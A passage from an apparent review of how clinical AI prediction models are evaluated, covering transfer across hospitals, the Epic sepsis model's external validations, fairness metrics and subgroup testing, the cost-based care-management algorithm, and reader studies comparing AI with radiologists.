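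The paper gives two values for the uncorrected R² in eICU, −0.115 and −0.170. It also describes fitting the recalibration line to MIMIC data. If so, the experiment did not test recalibration to local patients, although an improvement this large is hard to explain without eICU outcomes. Azam and Singh conclude that the 16-predictor model transferred worse than the 22-predictor one, but the reported errors imply that actual blood pressures varied less in one eICU test (a standard deviation of about 16 mmHg) than in the other (about 18), so the two models were probably tested on different patients. Regardless of these problems, the model performed poorly in eICU, where no version explained more than 2.4% of the variation in blood pressure.

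### Causal and statistical approaches

Azam and Singh also rebuilt the model with extra weight on MIMIC patients who resembled those in eICU, but R² was still −0.141. Such reweighting corrects for covariate shift, so its failure suggests that the relation between the predictors and blood pressure differed between the datasets, or that hospitals measured the predictors differently.

Butler and colleagues argue for a causal approach using a similar failure in an imaginary sepsis model. The model does badly at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there, but reweighting doesn't help. The model fails because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the right correction is to convert the readings. Investigators could not have found this cause through statistics alone, because a change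 in patients and a change in monitors can produce the same pattern in the data.

In the causal approach, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark which variables a change of hospital or policy would alter. One of Butler's examples is a model that detects lung cancer from smoking history, weight loss and other variables. If a country extends screening to more people, doctors will find cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. The diagram then has an arrow from screening policy to weight loss but none to smoking. A developer who expects the policy to change could make the model rely more on smoking history, though it would lose some accuracy today.

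Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, report better results with statistical methods. They used data from six hospitals in the US, Europe and Japan on patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The more two hospitals' patients differed, the worse a model from one was calibrated at the other (a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy). Each hospital appears in several pairs, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. Weighting the patients used to develop a model so that they resembled those in a published meta-analysis improved calibration in most settings and barely affected discrimination.

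They also propose that a hospital choosing between published models take the one whose development patients had an average outcome closest to that of the hospital's own patients. Models chosen this way were better calibrated and had a higher net benefit. The rule is easy to apply because it needs only one figure from each paper, and it makes sense because a model's average prediction tends to match the event rate in its development data.

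The case for causal methods rests more on argument than on direct comparisons with statistical methods. The two approaches also suit different problems. Reweighting, a statistical method, helped with the liver patients and with the Dutch heart-valve patients in the previous section, where hospitals were treating the same condition with the same operation. It requires data but little knowledge of why the data differ, which a causal diagram does require, and the diagram can be wrong. If a hospital's model is failing, it seems sensible to check first whether equipment, definitions or treatment policy have changed, because reweighting will not fix a change in how a monitor measures.

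### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it added a model to that software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. The model, a form of logistic regression built on 405,000 patient encounters, gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

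In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They tested how well the scores of adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 predicted sepsis, defined using criteria from two US government health agencies. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 27,697 patients had 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63.

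Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of stays, about 6,900, at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range. It caught 843 sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight to find one. They would have to check 109 to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

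In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reported Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

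The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but catch fewer than 33% of cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The benefit to the 183 patients is real, but they are 7% of the sepsis cases and about one in 38 of the flagged stays. Epic and the research team also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the team who described Epic's definition as imprecise because it was based on billing codes. The difference in definitions could explain part of the gap between the AUROC of 0.63 and Epic's own figures.

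Later tests of the same version suggest that poor tuning at one hospital doesn't explain the result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of the studies, AUROCs at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest were at the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions. But another Epic model, an index for detecting patients who are getting worse, performed almost as well as in Epic's own tests, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.80.

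Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor, a form of data leakage described earlier. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in August 2022. The company said it had started work in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version uses decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems that had tuned the new one (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the untuned second version at three Boston-area hospitals while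 clinicians could not see its output (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

| Test | Version | Encounters | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Nine hospitals | 1 | 806,717 | 0.54 to 0.72 | – |
| Four health systems | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
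| Four health systems | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Boston area | 2, untuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, since it scored higher on the same patients at all four health systems. But the rise from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.82 or more is larger than the real improvement, because the 2026 study included emergency visits, many by people at very low risk, who make ranking easier. Including these visits probably also explains why version 1 scored higher than before.

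Several figures in the 2026 study are less encouraging than the AUROC. Catching 60% of cases required a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so hospitals can't simply copy each other's thresholds. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, that excluded 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it gives advance warning of only about 42% of all cases. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

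Tuttle and colleagues found that the model's measured performance depends heavily on how it is scored. The usual method takes one score per hospital stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This ignores false alarms that septic patients set off earlier. It also favours the model because most patients without sepsis leave within hours and have little time to set off a false alarm. By this method, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers instead checked each hourly prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions but found higher AUROCs, of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model or because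 they did not average over separate hours of the stay.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Why a useful model can look worse

A correct warning that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm in later evaluations. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that the resulting error grows as the model becomes more useful.

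The 1,000 imaginary patients from earlier sections (700 with a risk of 1%, 200 with 12% and 100 with 40%) show how large the effect can be. Suppose a model predicts each patient's risk correctly and doctors treat the 100 high-risk patients.

| Effect of treatment on the high-risk group | Events | Observed/expected ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Risk falls from 40% to 20% | 51 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
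| Risk falls from 40% to 10% | 41 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The model is the same in every row, but its predictions look least accurate in the row where patients have the best outcomes. An analyst who saw only the last row might conclude that the model had drifted and refit it to the new outcomes. The refitted model would predict a 10% risk for the high-risk patients. Doctors who use a treatment threshold of 20% would then stop treating these patients, and their actual risk would return to 40%.

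One remedy is to hide the model's output for a random selection of patients and measure its accuracy only in those patients. This gives a fair estimate, but it is hard to justify once clinicians rely on the model, because patients whose output is hidden may get worse care.

Using a model can also make it look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition that Wong and colleagues used. Some patients might therefore have counted as septic because of the alert. The effect was probably small, because they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

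### How often models are updated and tested locally

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes every model as having an expiry date, usually unstated, and notes that researchers have documented many cases of calibration worsening over time. Siguachi and Williams (2026) reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI from March 2020 to December 2021 and found that 9% mentioned a plan or method for updating the model. The same results had already appeared in *A Scoping Review of AI/ML Algorithm Updating Practices for Model Continuity* (2025), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Only 2% of the models were in use, and a model that is not in use has little need for an update plan. The review therefore shows how often researchers mention updating, but gives little evidence of how often hospitals update the models they use.

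The best evidence on hospitals comes from an annual US survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The table covers the hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Check | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
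|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Other accounts of the 2023 survey give much lower figures for testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using such models tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. These figures are close to those for "all or most models" in the table, so the accounts probably differ in what they count as testing, not in what they found hospitals did.

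The figures probably overstate somewhat how much testing hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and although Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size and type, hospitals that pay attention to their software may have been more willing to reply. Usually one person, often the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. Almost no respondents said their hospital did no testing, but up to a fifth didn't know. Larger hospitals, which have more patients to test on, and hospitals belonging to a group were more likely to test models locally.

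The survey also doesn't measure how good the tests were. A hospital could report that it had evaluated a model for accuracy whether it had once calculated an AUROC on a few hundred old records or plotted calibration on thousands of recent patients.

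## Checking performance across patient groups

The word "bias" has different meanings in that hospital survey and in PROBAST. A hospital that tests a model for bias is checking whether it works less well for some groups of patients, such as women or Black patients, than for others. PROBAST reviewers look for flaws that make a study's results misleading. Either problem can occur without the other. A careful test on 20,000 patients might show that a model misses twice as many cancers in women as in men. A study with leaked data might report the same excellent sensitivity for both sexes, but the leak would make both figures unreliable.

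### The main checks and why they conflict

Most checks calculate a familiar measure separately for each group. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the most common checks under the names that fairness researchers use. Calibration by group is another check.

| What should be equal across groups | Name |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Equal opportunity |
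| False positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom the model flags | Predictive equality |
| Both of these rates | Equalised odds |
| Positive predictive value | Predictive parity |
| Share of all patients whom the model flags | Demographic parity |
| Observed frequency of the outcome among patients with the same predicted risk | Calibration by group |

Demographic parity rarely suits medicine, because a disease is often more common in one group than another. The same fact sets the other checks against each other. If p is the share of a group with the disease, the true positives make up p × sensitivity of the group. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the false positives by the healthy share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

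FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Suppose a model has a predictive value of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.8 in each of two patient groups, but the disease is three times as common in one group as in the other.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 53 of 900 | 160 of 700 |
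| False positive rate | 5.9% | 22.9% |

A healthy person in the second group is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in the first. Lowering the second group's false positive rate to 5.9% while keeping its sensitivity at 0.8 would raise its predictive value to 85%, compared with 60% in the first group. Sensitivity, false positive rate and predictive value can all match across the groups only if the disease is equally common in both or the model never flags a healthy person.

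### Which measure should count

Researchers disagree about which of these measures matters most for patients. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, focused on missed disease. If software sorts X-rays by urgency, an ill patient whom it labels healthy may wait a long time for care, while one with the wrong diagnosis at least sees a doctor who can correct it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, preferred calibration for a programme with limited places, where patients with the same score should have the same need, whatever their race.

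These positions lead to different decisions even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose group A is the 1,000 imaginary patients from earlier sections, with 700 at 1% risk, 200 at 12% and 100 at 40%. Group B has 400, 300 and 300 patients at those risks. Doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 20%, so they treat only those at 40%. They treat 40 of the 71 patients in group A who would have the event (56%) and 120 of the 160 in group B (75%). To raise group A's figure to 75%, they would have to treat about 110 of its patients at 12% risk while leaving group B's patients at the same risk untreated. Someone who favours calibration would call that unfair, while someone who favours equal sensitivity would point out that a single threshold leaves 44% of future cases in group A untreated.

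Setting a different threshold for each group is the simplest way to equalise error rates, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems with it. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold accurately. The number of thresholds multiplies when developers combine sex, race and insurance. People also describe their own race differently at different times. Finally, sometimes the only way to equalise the rates is to deliberately worsen the predictions for one group.

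Another view is that a model should be judged by its net benefit in each group, which measures whether using the model helps that group. In the example with the false alarms, suppose doctors treat at a risk of 20%, so that each false positive offsets a quarter of the benefit of a true positive. In the group where 10% have the disease, the model's net benefit is 0.080 − 0.053/4, or 0.067. The best policy without a model is to treat nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, so the model adds the full 0.067. In the group where 30% have the disease, the model's net benefit is 0.240 − 0.160/4, or 0.200, but treating everyone would give 0.125, so the model adds 0.075. The two groups gain almost equally, despite the fourfold difference in false positive rates.

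Checking net benefit in each group seems the best place to start, since a group would be better off without the model if the model's net benefit for that group is lower than that of the best policy without a model. But this check does not settle how large a difference in benefit between groups is acceptable. *What makes clinical machine learning fair*, an ethics framework, argues that a difference affecting any group deserves scrutiny, whether or not the group is socially disadvantaged, but that some differences matter more ethically than others.

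Comparing AUROCs between patient groups is common but can mislead, because the groups differ in case mix. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 1.29 million respondents to a US telephone survey. The AUROC was 0.742 for people under 40 and 0.607 for those aged 60 and over, a difference they describe as severe bias. But age was the model's most important predictor, and it may be much less useful for distinguishing between people who are all 60 or over. They report net benefit only for the whole population, so their results do not show whether older people would be worse off with the model.

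### What small groups can show

The 95% margin of error for an observed sensitivity s is roughly

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s)/n)

where n is the number of patients in the group who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 80%, the margin is about 18 percentage points with 20 cases and 6 points with 200. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients and 10% of its members have the disease. A test needs 4,000 patients to include 20 of the group's cases, and 40,000 to include 200. The margin for a difference between two groups is wider still, at about 8 points with 200 cases in each.

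In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of calculation to software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays. They judged 14 of 21 test datasets probably too small to compare men with women, although each sex makes up about half of most populations. They required about 139 cases of each sex, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. This standard was lenient, because the difference between the sexes would still have a margin of error of about 7 points.

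A model's overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in one group of patients. If overall sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of the cases, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%, provided the model caught every case in men. For a group that makes up 14% of the cases, it could be zero. These are the lowest values arithmetically possible, and real gaps are probably much smaller.

A study that finds no difference between small patient groups has not shown that a model performs equally well for them. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI*, a 2026 test of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, found broadly consistent performance by age and sex, but the confidence intervals for racial and ethnic minorities were too wide for a firm conclusion. Missing data can prevent such comparisons even in large datasets. Pall and colleagues had data on more than a million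 people but could not compare racial groups because 44% of the race and ethnicity data was missing.

Merging small groups gives more cases but can hide differences within them. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) cites evidence that broad racial categories may understate disparities. When a program searches many groups for poor performance, some will look bad by chance, so its findings need checking in new patients. One such search, in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), found a sensitivity of 10% (±10 points) for men with a high body mass index and 39% (±18 points) for another group.

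### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

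At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor, but blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until those on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

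The algorithm did not use race. Its developers used the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for need, and it predicted those costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care and unequal treatment within the health system explain the difference. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' need. Calibration by group, measured against cost, did not reveal this. Checks based on error rates or predictive value have the same weakness because they also compare predictions with the recorded outcome. A demographic parity check does not use the outcome, but it would have made the algorithm appear to favour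 Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically.

To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for a smaller share of costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but a larger share of active chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%). Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

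The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, describes AEquity, a method for catching such problems before a model goes into use. It reports that AEquity could identify the least biased of three outcomes from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The method can find a better outcome than cost only if developers have recorded one.

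### Chest X-rays and missed disease

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined. Together, the collections contained 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. One label the networks predicted was "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients who received this label.

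Only one collection, MIMIC-CXR, recorded race and insurance. In its 371,858 images, underdiagnosis was more common among women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often more common still among patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

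The networks also labelled fewer healthy people in these groups as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks selectively underdiagnosed these groups, since random error would have increased both kinds of mistake. But correct predictions can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, group A has a lower risk than group B, and a single threshold misses more of group A's future cases (44% against 25%) and flags fewer of its other patients (6% against 21%). Disease was much rarer among the youngest patients, so the difference in risk probably explains some of the age gap, but it may explain less of the gaps by race and insurance.

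The measures conflict here too. Among patients the networks labelled "no finding", women were less likely than men to be ill, and younger people less likely than older people. By that measure, the networks did better for women and younger people, two of the groups they underdiagnosed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to differences in how common disease was in each group. Whatever the cause, an ill patient wrongly labelled "no finding" can still have their scan moved to the back of the queue.

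The pattern was different in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The result for people over 80 depends on very few images, and the hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. In all three collections, software had extracted the labels from written reports, and nobody had tested how accurate it was for each group. If radiologists miss more disease in some groups, the labels contain the same errors, much as the cost data reflected unequal access to care.

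Later studies have found performance gaps between patient groups in other models. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network performed better on men than on women in all three datasets examined, and best on patients aged 40 to 64. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model, trained on both images and text, and found that its performance varied more between groups than radiologists' did. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

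### Whether corrections last at new hospitals

The most thorough test of corrections is a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using standard training and five methods meant to make models fairer or less reliant on misleading patterns. Some of these methods give more weight to small groups, and others penalise a network for retaining information about a patient's race, sex or age.

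The corrections worked on data from the same source as the training data. With standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 and over. Several corrected networks closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But the conflict between measures also appeared in this real data. Among networks that predicted "no finding", those with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration (a correlation of −0.85 for age groups).

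Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. A network with a high AUROC on its home data usually had a high one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they examined, networks that were fairer at home tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the relation was positive but weak. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate there, but on X-rays from Boston the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men.

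Corrections therefore often fail to carry over to other sites, but in the other eight combinations, fairness at the original site was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere. Networks that retained less information about patients' race, sex and age also tended to be fairer at new hospitals, so developers can select for this before they have outside data. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports better results from adding synthetic images to the training data. The 84% reduction in the cost algorithm's bias comes from the manufacturer's own data, so it does not show how well a corrected outcome works elsewhere. A hospital that buys a corrected model would still have to compare the model's performance across groups of its own patients.

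### How often researchers check

Recent reviews find that most published studies do not allow readers to compare a model's performance across patient groups. The reviews' figures differ widely, mainly because the reviewers counted different things. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, supplies one row of the table.

| Review | Studies | What the reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
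| Siguachi and Williams | 390 clinical AI studies, 2020–21 | Patients' race or ethnicity | 16% |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 tests of commercial radiology AI | Number of patients by sex, age or race | 72% |
| Walston and colleagues | The same 545 | Number of patients by race or ethnicity | 8% |
| Walston and colleagues | The same 545 | Results by group, with group sizes | 14% |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 121 studies | Results by group, or an attempt at correction | 7% |
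| Rountree and colleagues | 45 highly cited papers on risk models | Formal fairness measures | 0% |

Studies describe their patients far more often than they test the model on each group. In Walston's review, 366 of the 453 studies that could have included both sexes gave the numbers of men and women, but only 59 of those 366 gave results for each sex. Eight of the 545 studies gave both the number of patients and the results by race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report results by group. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer-funded studies were no better or worse than others. One person searched for and selected the studies, so the review may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the overall findings.

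Rountree and colleagues found that papers fairly often compared AUROCs between groups, but none used or discussed measures designed for judging fairness, hence the zero in the last row. They chose well-known papers on heart disease and COVID-19 instead of searching systematically, so their findings apply to prominent work in those two fields. Of the 45 papers, 24 included data on race or ethnicity, a much higher share than in the broader reviews. But in 13 of the 14 heart-disease papers with such data, more than half the patients belonged to a single group.

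Even fewer studies try to correct bias, and reviewers seldom count these attempts separately. The palliative-care review counts eight studies that either tried to correct bias or reported results by group. In one of the eight, the researchers left race out of the model to reduce bias. The cost algorithm's developers had also left out race, but this did not reduce the algorithm's bias.

Researchers can check performance across patient groups when they have enough data. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024) calculated fairness measures for a model that predicts cancer deaths, using data from 43,274 patients, and found no statistical evidence of racial bias. Hospitals' answers to the 2024 survey suggest that they may also run checks they never publish.

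Collins and colleagues say that researchers should be expected to test models in important patient groups, especially when samples are large enough. Small studies could still help by publishing their counts of correct and incorrect results for each group, so that reviewers could add them together. Reviewers currently have little to combine, as 135 of the 252 commercial products in Walston's review had only one published test.

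## Comparing models with clinicians and running them silently

Reader studies and silent trials test a model without changing anyone's care. In a reader study, clinicians and a model judge the same stored cases. This can show whether the model reads scans better than the radiologist who would otherwise read them, which an AUROC alone does not show. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients, but the people treating them cannot see its output. This tests whether a model that did well on stored data also works on records as they arrive, with gaps and delays.

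### How a reader study works

Researchers assemble a set of cases, usually scans or photographs, and determine the correct answer for each. Several clinicians, known as readers, then judge the cases independently. The researchers run the model on the same cases and compare its sensitivity and specificity with the readers'.

The reference standard, which supplies the correct answers, can favour either the clinicians or the model. For diagnoses on which experts disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) suggests using a consensus of specialists, extra laboratory tests, or what later happened to the patient. Studies covered by *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* used anything from expert consensus to routine clinical notes. If a panel of radiologists sets the answers, readers with the same training may share the panel's mistakes and get credit for them, while a model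 that spots a fracture the panel missed is marked down for a false positive. If the model was trained on the same panel's labels, the reference standard would favour the model instead.

A biopsy is more objective, but many patients never have one. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (December 2025) covers ten studies, all retrospective. In one, 46% of the patients had no biopsy, and the researchers presumed that they had no cancer. Doctors mostly biopsy men whose scans look suspicious, so if the original radiologist overlooked a cancer, the researchers would probably classify the patient as healthy and count a model's correct detection as a false positive.

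Disease also tends to be far more common in case sets than in a clinic. If 5 in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, a set with 100 cancers would need 20,000 mammograms, too many for volunteers to read. Researchers therefore enrich the set, for example by mixing 100 cancers with 100 normal scans. Among the studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the median test set had the disease in 44% of cases. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on that share, but they depend on which cases the researchers pick. Readers who know that half the scans are abnormal may also call more of them abnormal than they would at work.

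Finally, clinicians reading images for a study often lack information they would normally have. A doctor who knows that a patient fell on an outstretched hand and has pain at the base of the thumb will look closely at one small wrist bone. In 33 of the 81 studies in Nagendran's review, clinicians saw only the image. This puts them at a disadvantage, but not a model that uses only the image. The comparison is fair for skill at reading images, but it probably understates how well clinicians diagnose patients.

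### A commercial system sits a radiology exam

Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, tested a commercial system on mock versions of an exam that UK radiologists must pass before they can practise independently. In one part of the exam, candidates have 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays and need 27 correct answers. The college declined to release old papers, so the researchers used ten mock exams that the lead author had written for trainees. Two consultant radiologists had checked the answers, using follow-up scans where available. Of the 300 X-rays, 149 showed an abnormality. As in the real exam, candidates received no clinical information. All 26 human candidates had passed the real exam within the previous year.

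The system, Smarturgences, looks for seven problems on chest and limb X-rays, including fractures, dislocations and collapsed lungs. Its certification does not cover the skull, spine or abdomen, and the system gave no answer for 41 of the images. Shelmerdine and colleagues scored those 41 in four ways.

| Treatment of the 41 unanswered X-rays | Correct answers | Accuracy | Exams passed |
|---|---|---|---|
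| Leave them out | 206 of 259 | 79.5% | 2 of 10 |
| Assume the answer "normal" | 232 of 300 | 77.3% | 1 of 10 |
| Assume the answer "abnormal" | 221 of 300 | 73.7% | 1 of 10 |
| Mark them wrong | 206 of 300 | 68.7% | 0 of 10 |
| Average radiologist, all X-rays | 256 of 300 | 85.2% | 4 of 10 |

The paper says that the system passed no exams under the third method, but its own counts show 29 correct answers out of 30 on one of them. The college would mark a human candidate's missing answers as wrong, and doing the same for the system is a suitable way to judge whether it could replace a radiologist. A hospital that planned to use the system only on chests and limbs would learn more from the first row.

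On the 259 X-rays it could interpret, the system had a sensitivity of 83.6%, almost the same as the radiologists' 84.1%. Its specificity was 75.2%, compared with their 87.3%, so it raised about twice as many false alarms. The system also labels each finding as certain or doubtful. Counting only the certain findings raises specificity to 90% and lowers sensitivity to 69% (92 of 134 abnormal X-rays, although the paper prints 66.7%). Accuracy stays at 79%, so it doesn't reveal that the system now raises fewer false alarms but misses nearly a third of the abnormal X-rays.

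Because half the X-rays were abnormal, the false alarms look less serious than they would be in practice. At that rate, about 77% of the system's positive findings would be right, compared with 87% of the radiologists'. In a clinic where 10% of X-rays are abnormal, those figures would fall to 27% and 42%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

Passing or failing is a crude measure, since someone who gets 85% of such X-rays right has only about a one in three chance of scoring 27 out of 30. The average radiologist passed only four of the mock exams, so these were probably also harder than the real one. The radiologists worked remotely, unsupervised and untimed, so some may not have done their best. Shelmerdine and colleagues call the study prospective, but only the readings were new. The X-rays came from existing teaching sets, not from newly arriving patients.

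The errors may be more useful to a hospital than the ranking. Of the 20 X-rays that most radiologists got wrong, the system got ten right, including several fractures in hands and feet. But it was wrong on 14 of the 148 X-rays that more than 90% of the radiologists got right. One of the 14 showed Paget's disease, a bone disorder that the system was not built to detect. Since people and software make different mistakes, a radiologist working with the system might do better than either alone, but this study did not test that.

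### Clinicians with and without a model

To find out whether a model helps, researchers compare clinicians' judgments with and without its output. In the usual design, each clinician judges every case twice, once with the model and once without. Researchers leave some weeks between the sessions so that the clinicians forget the cases, and often have half of them start with the model in case the order matters. The analysis has to allow for variation between clinicians as well as between cases, because three radiologists who each read 1,000 scans provide a precise estimate for those three but a poor one for radiologists in general.

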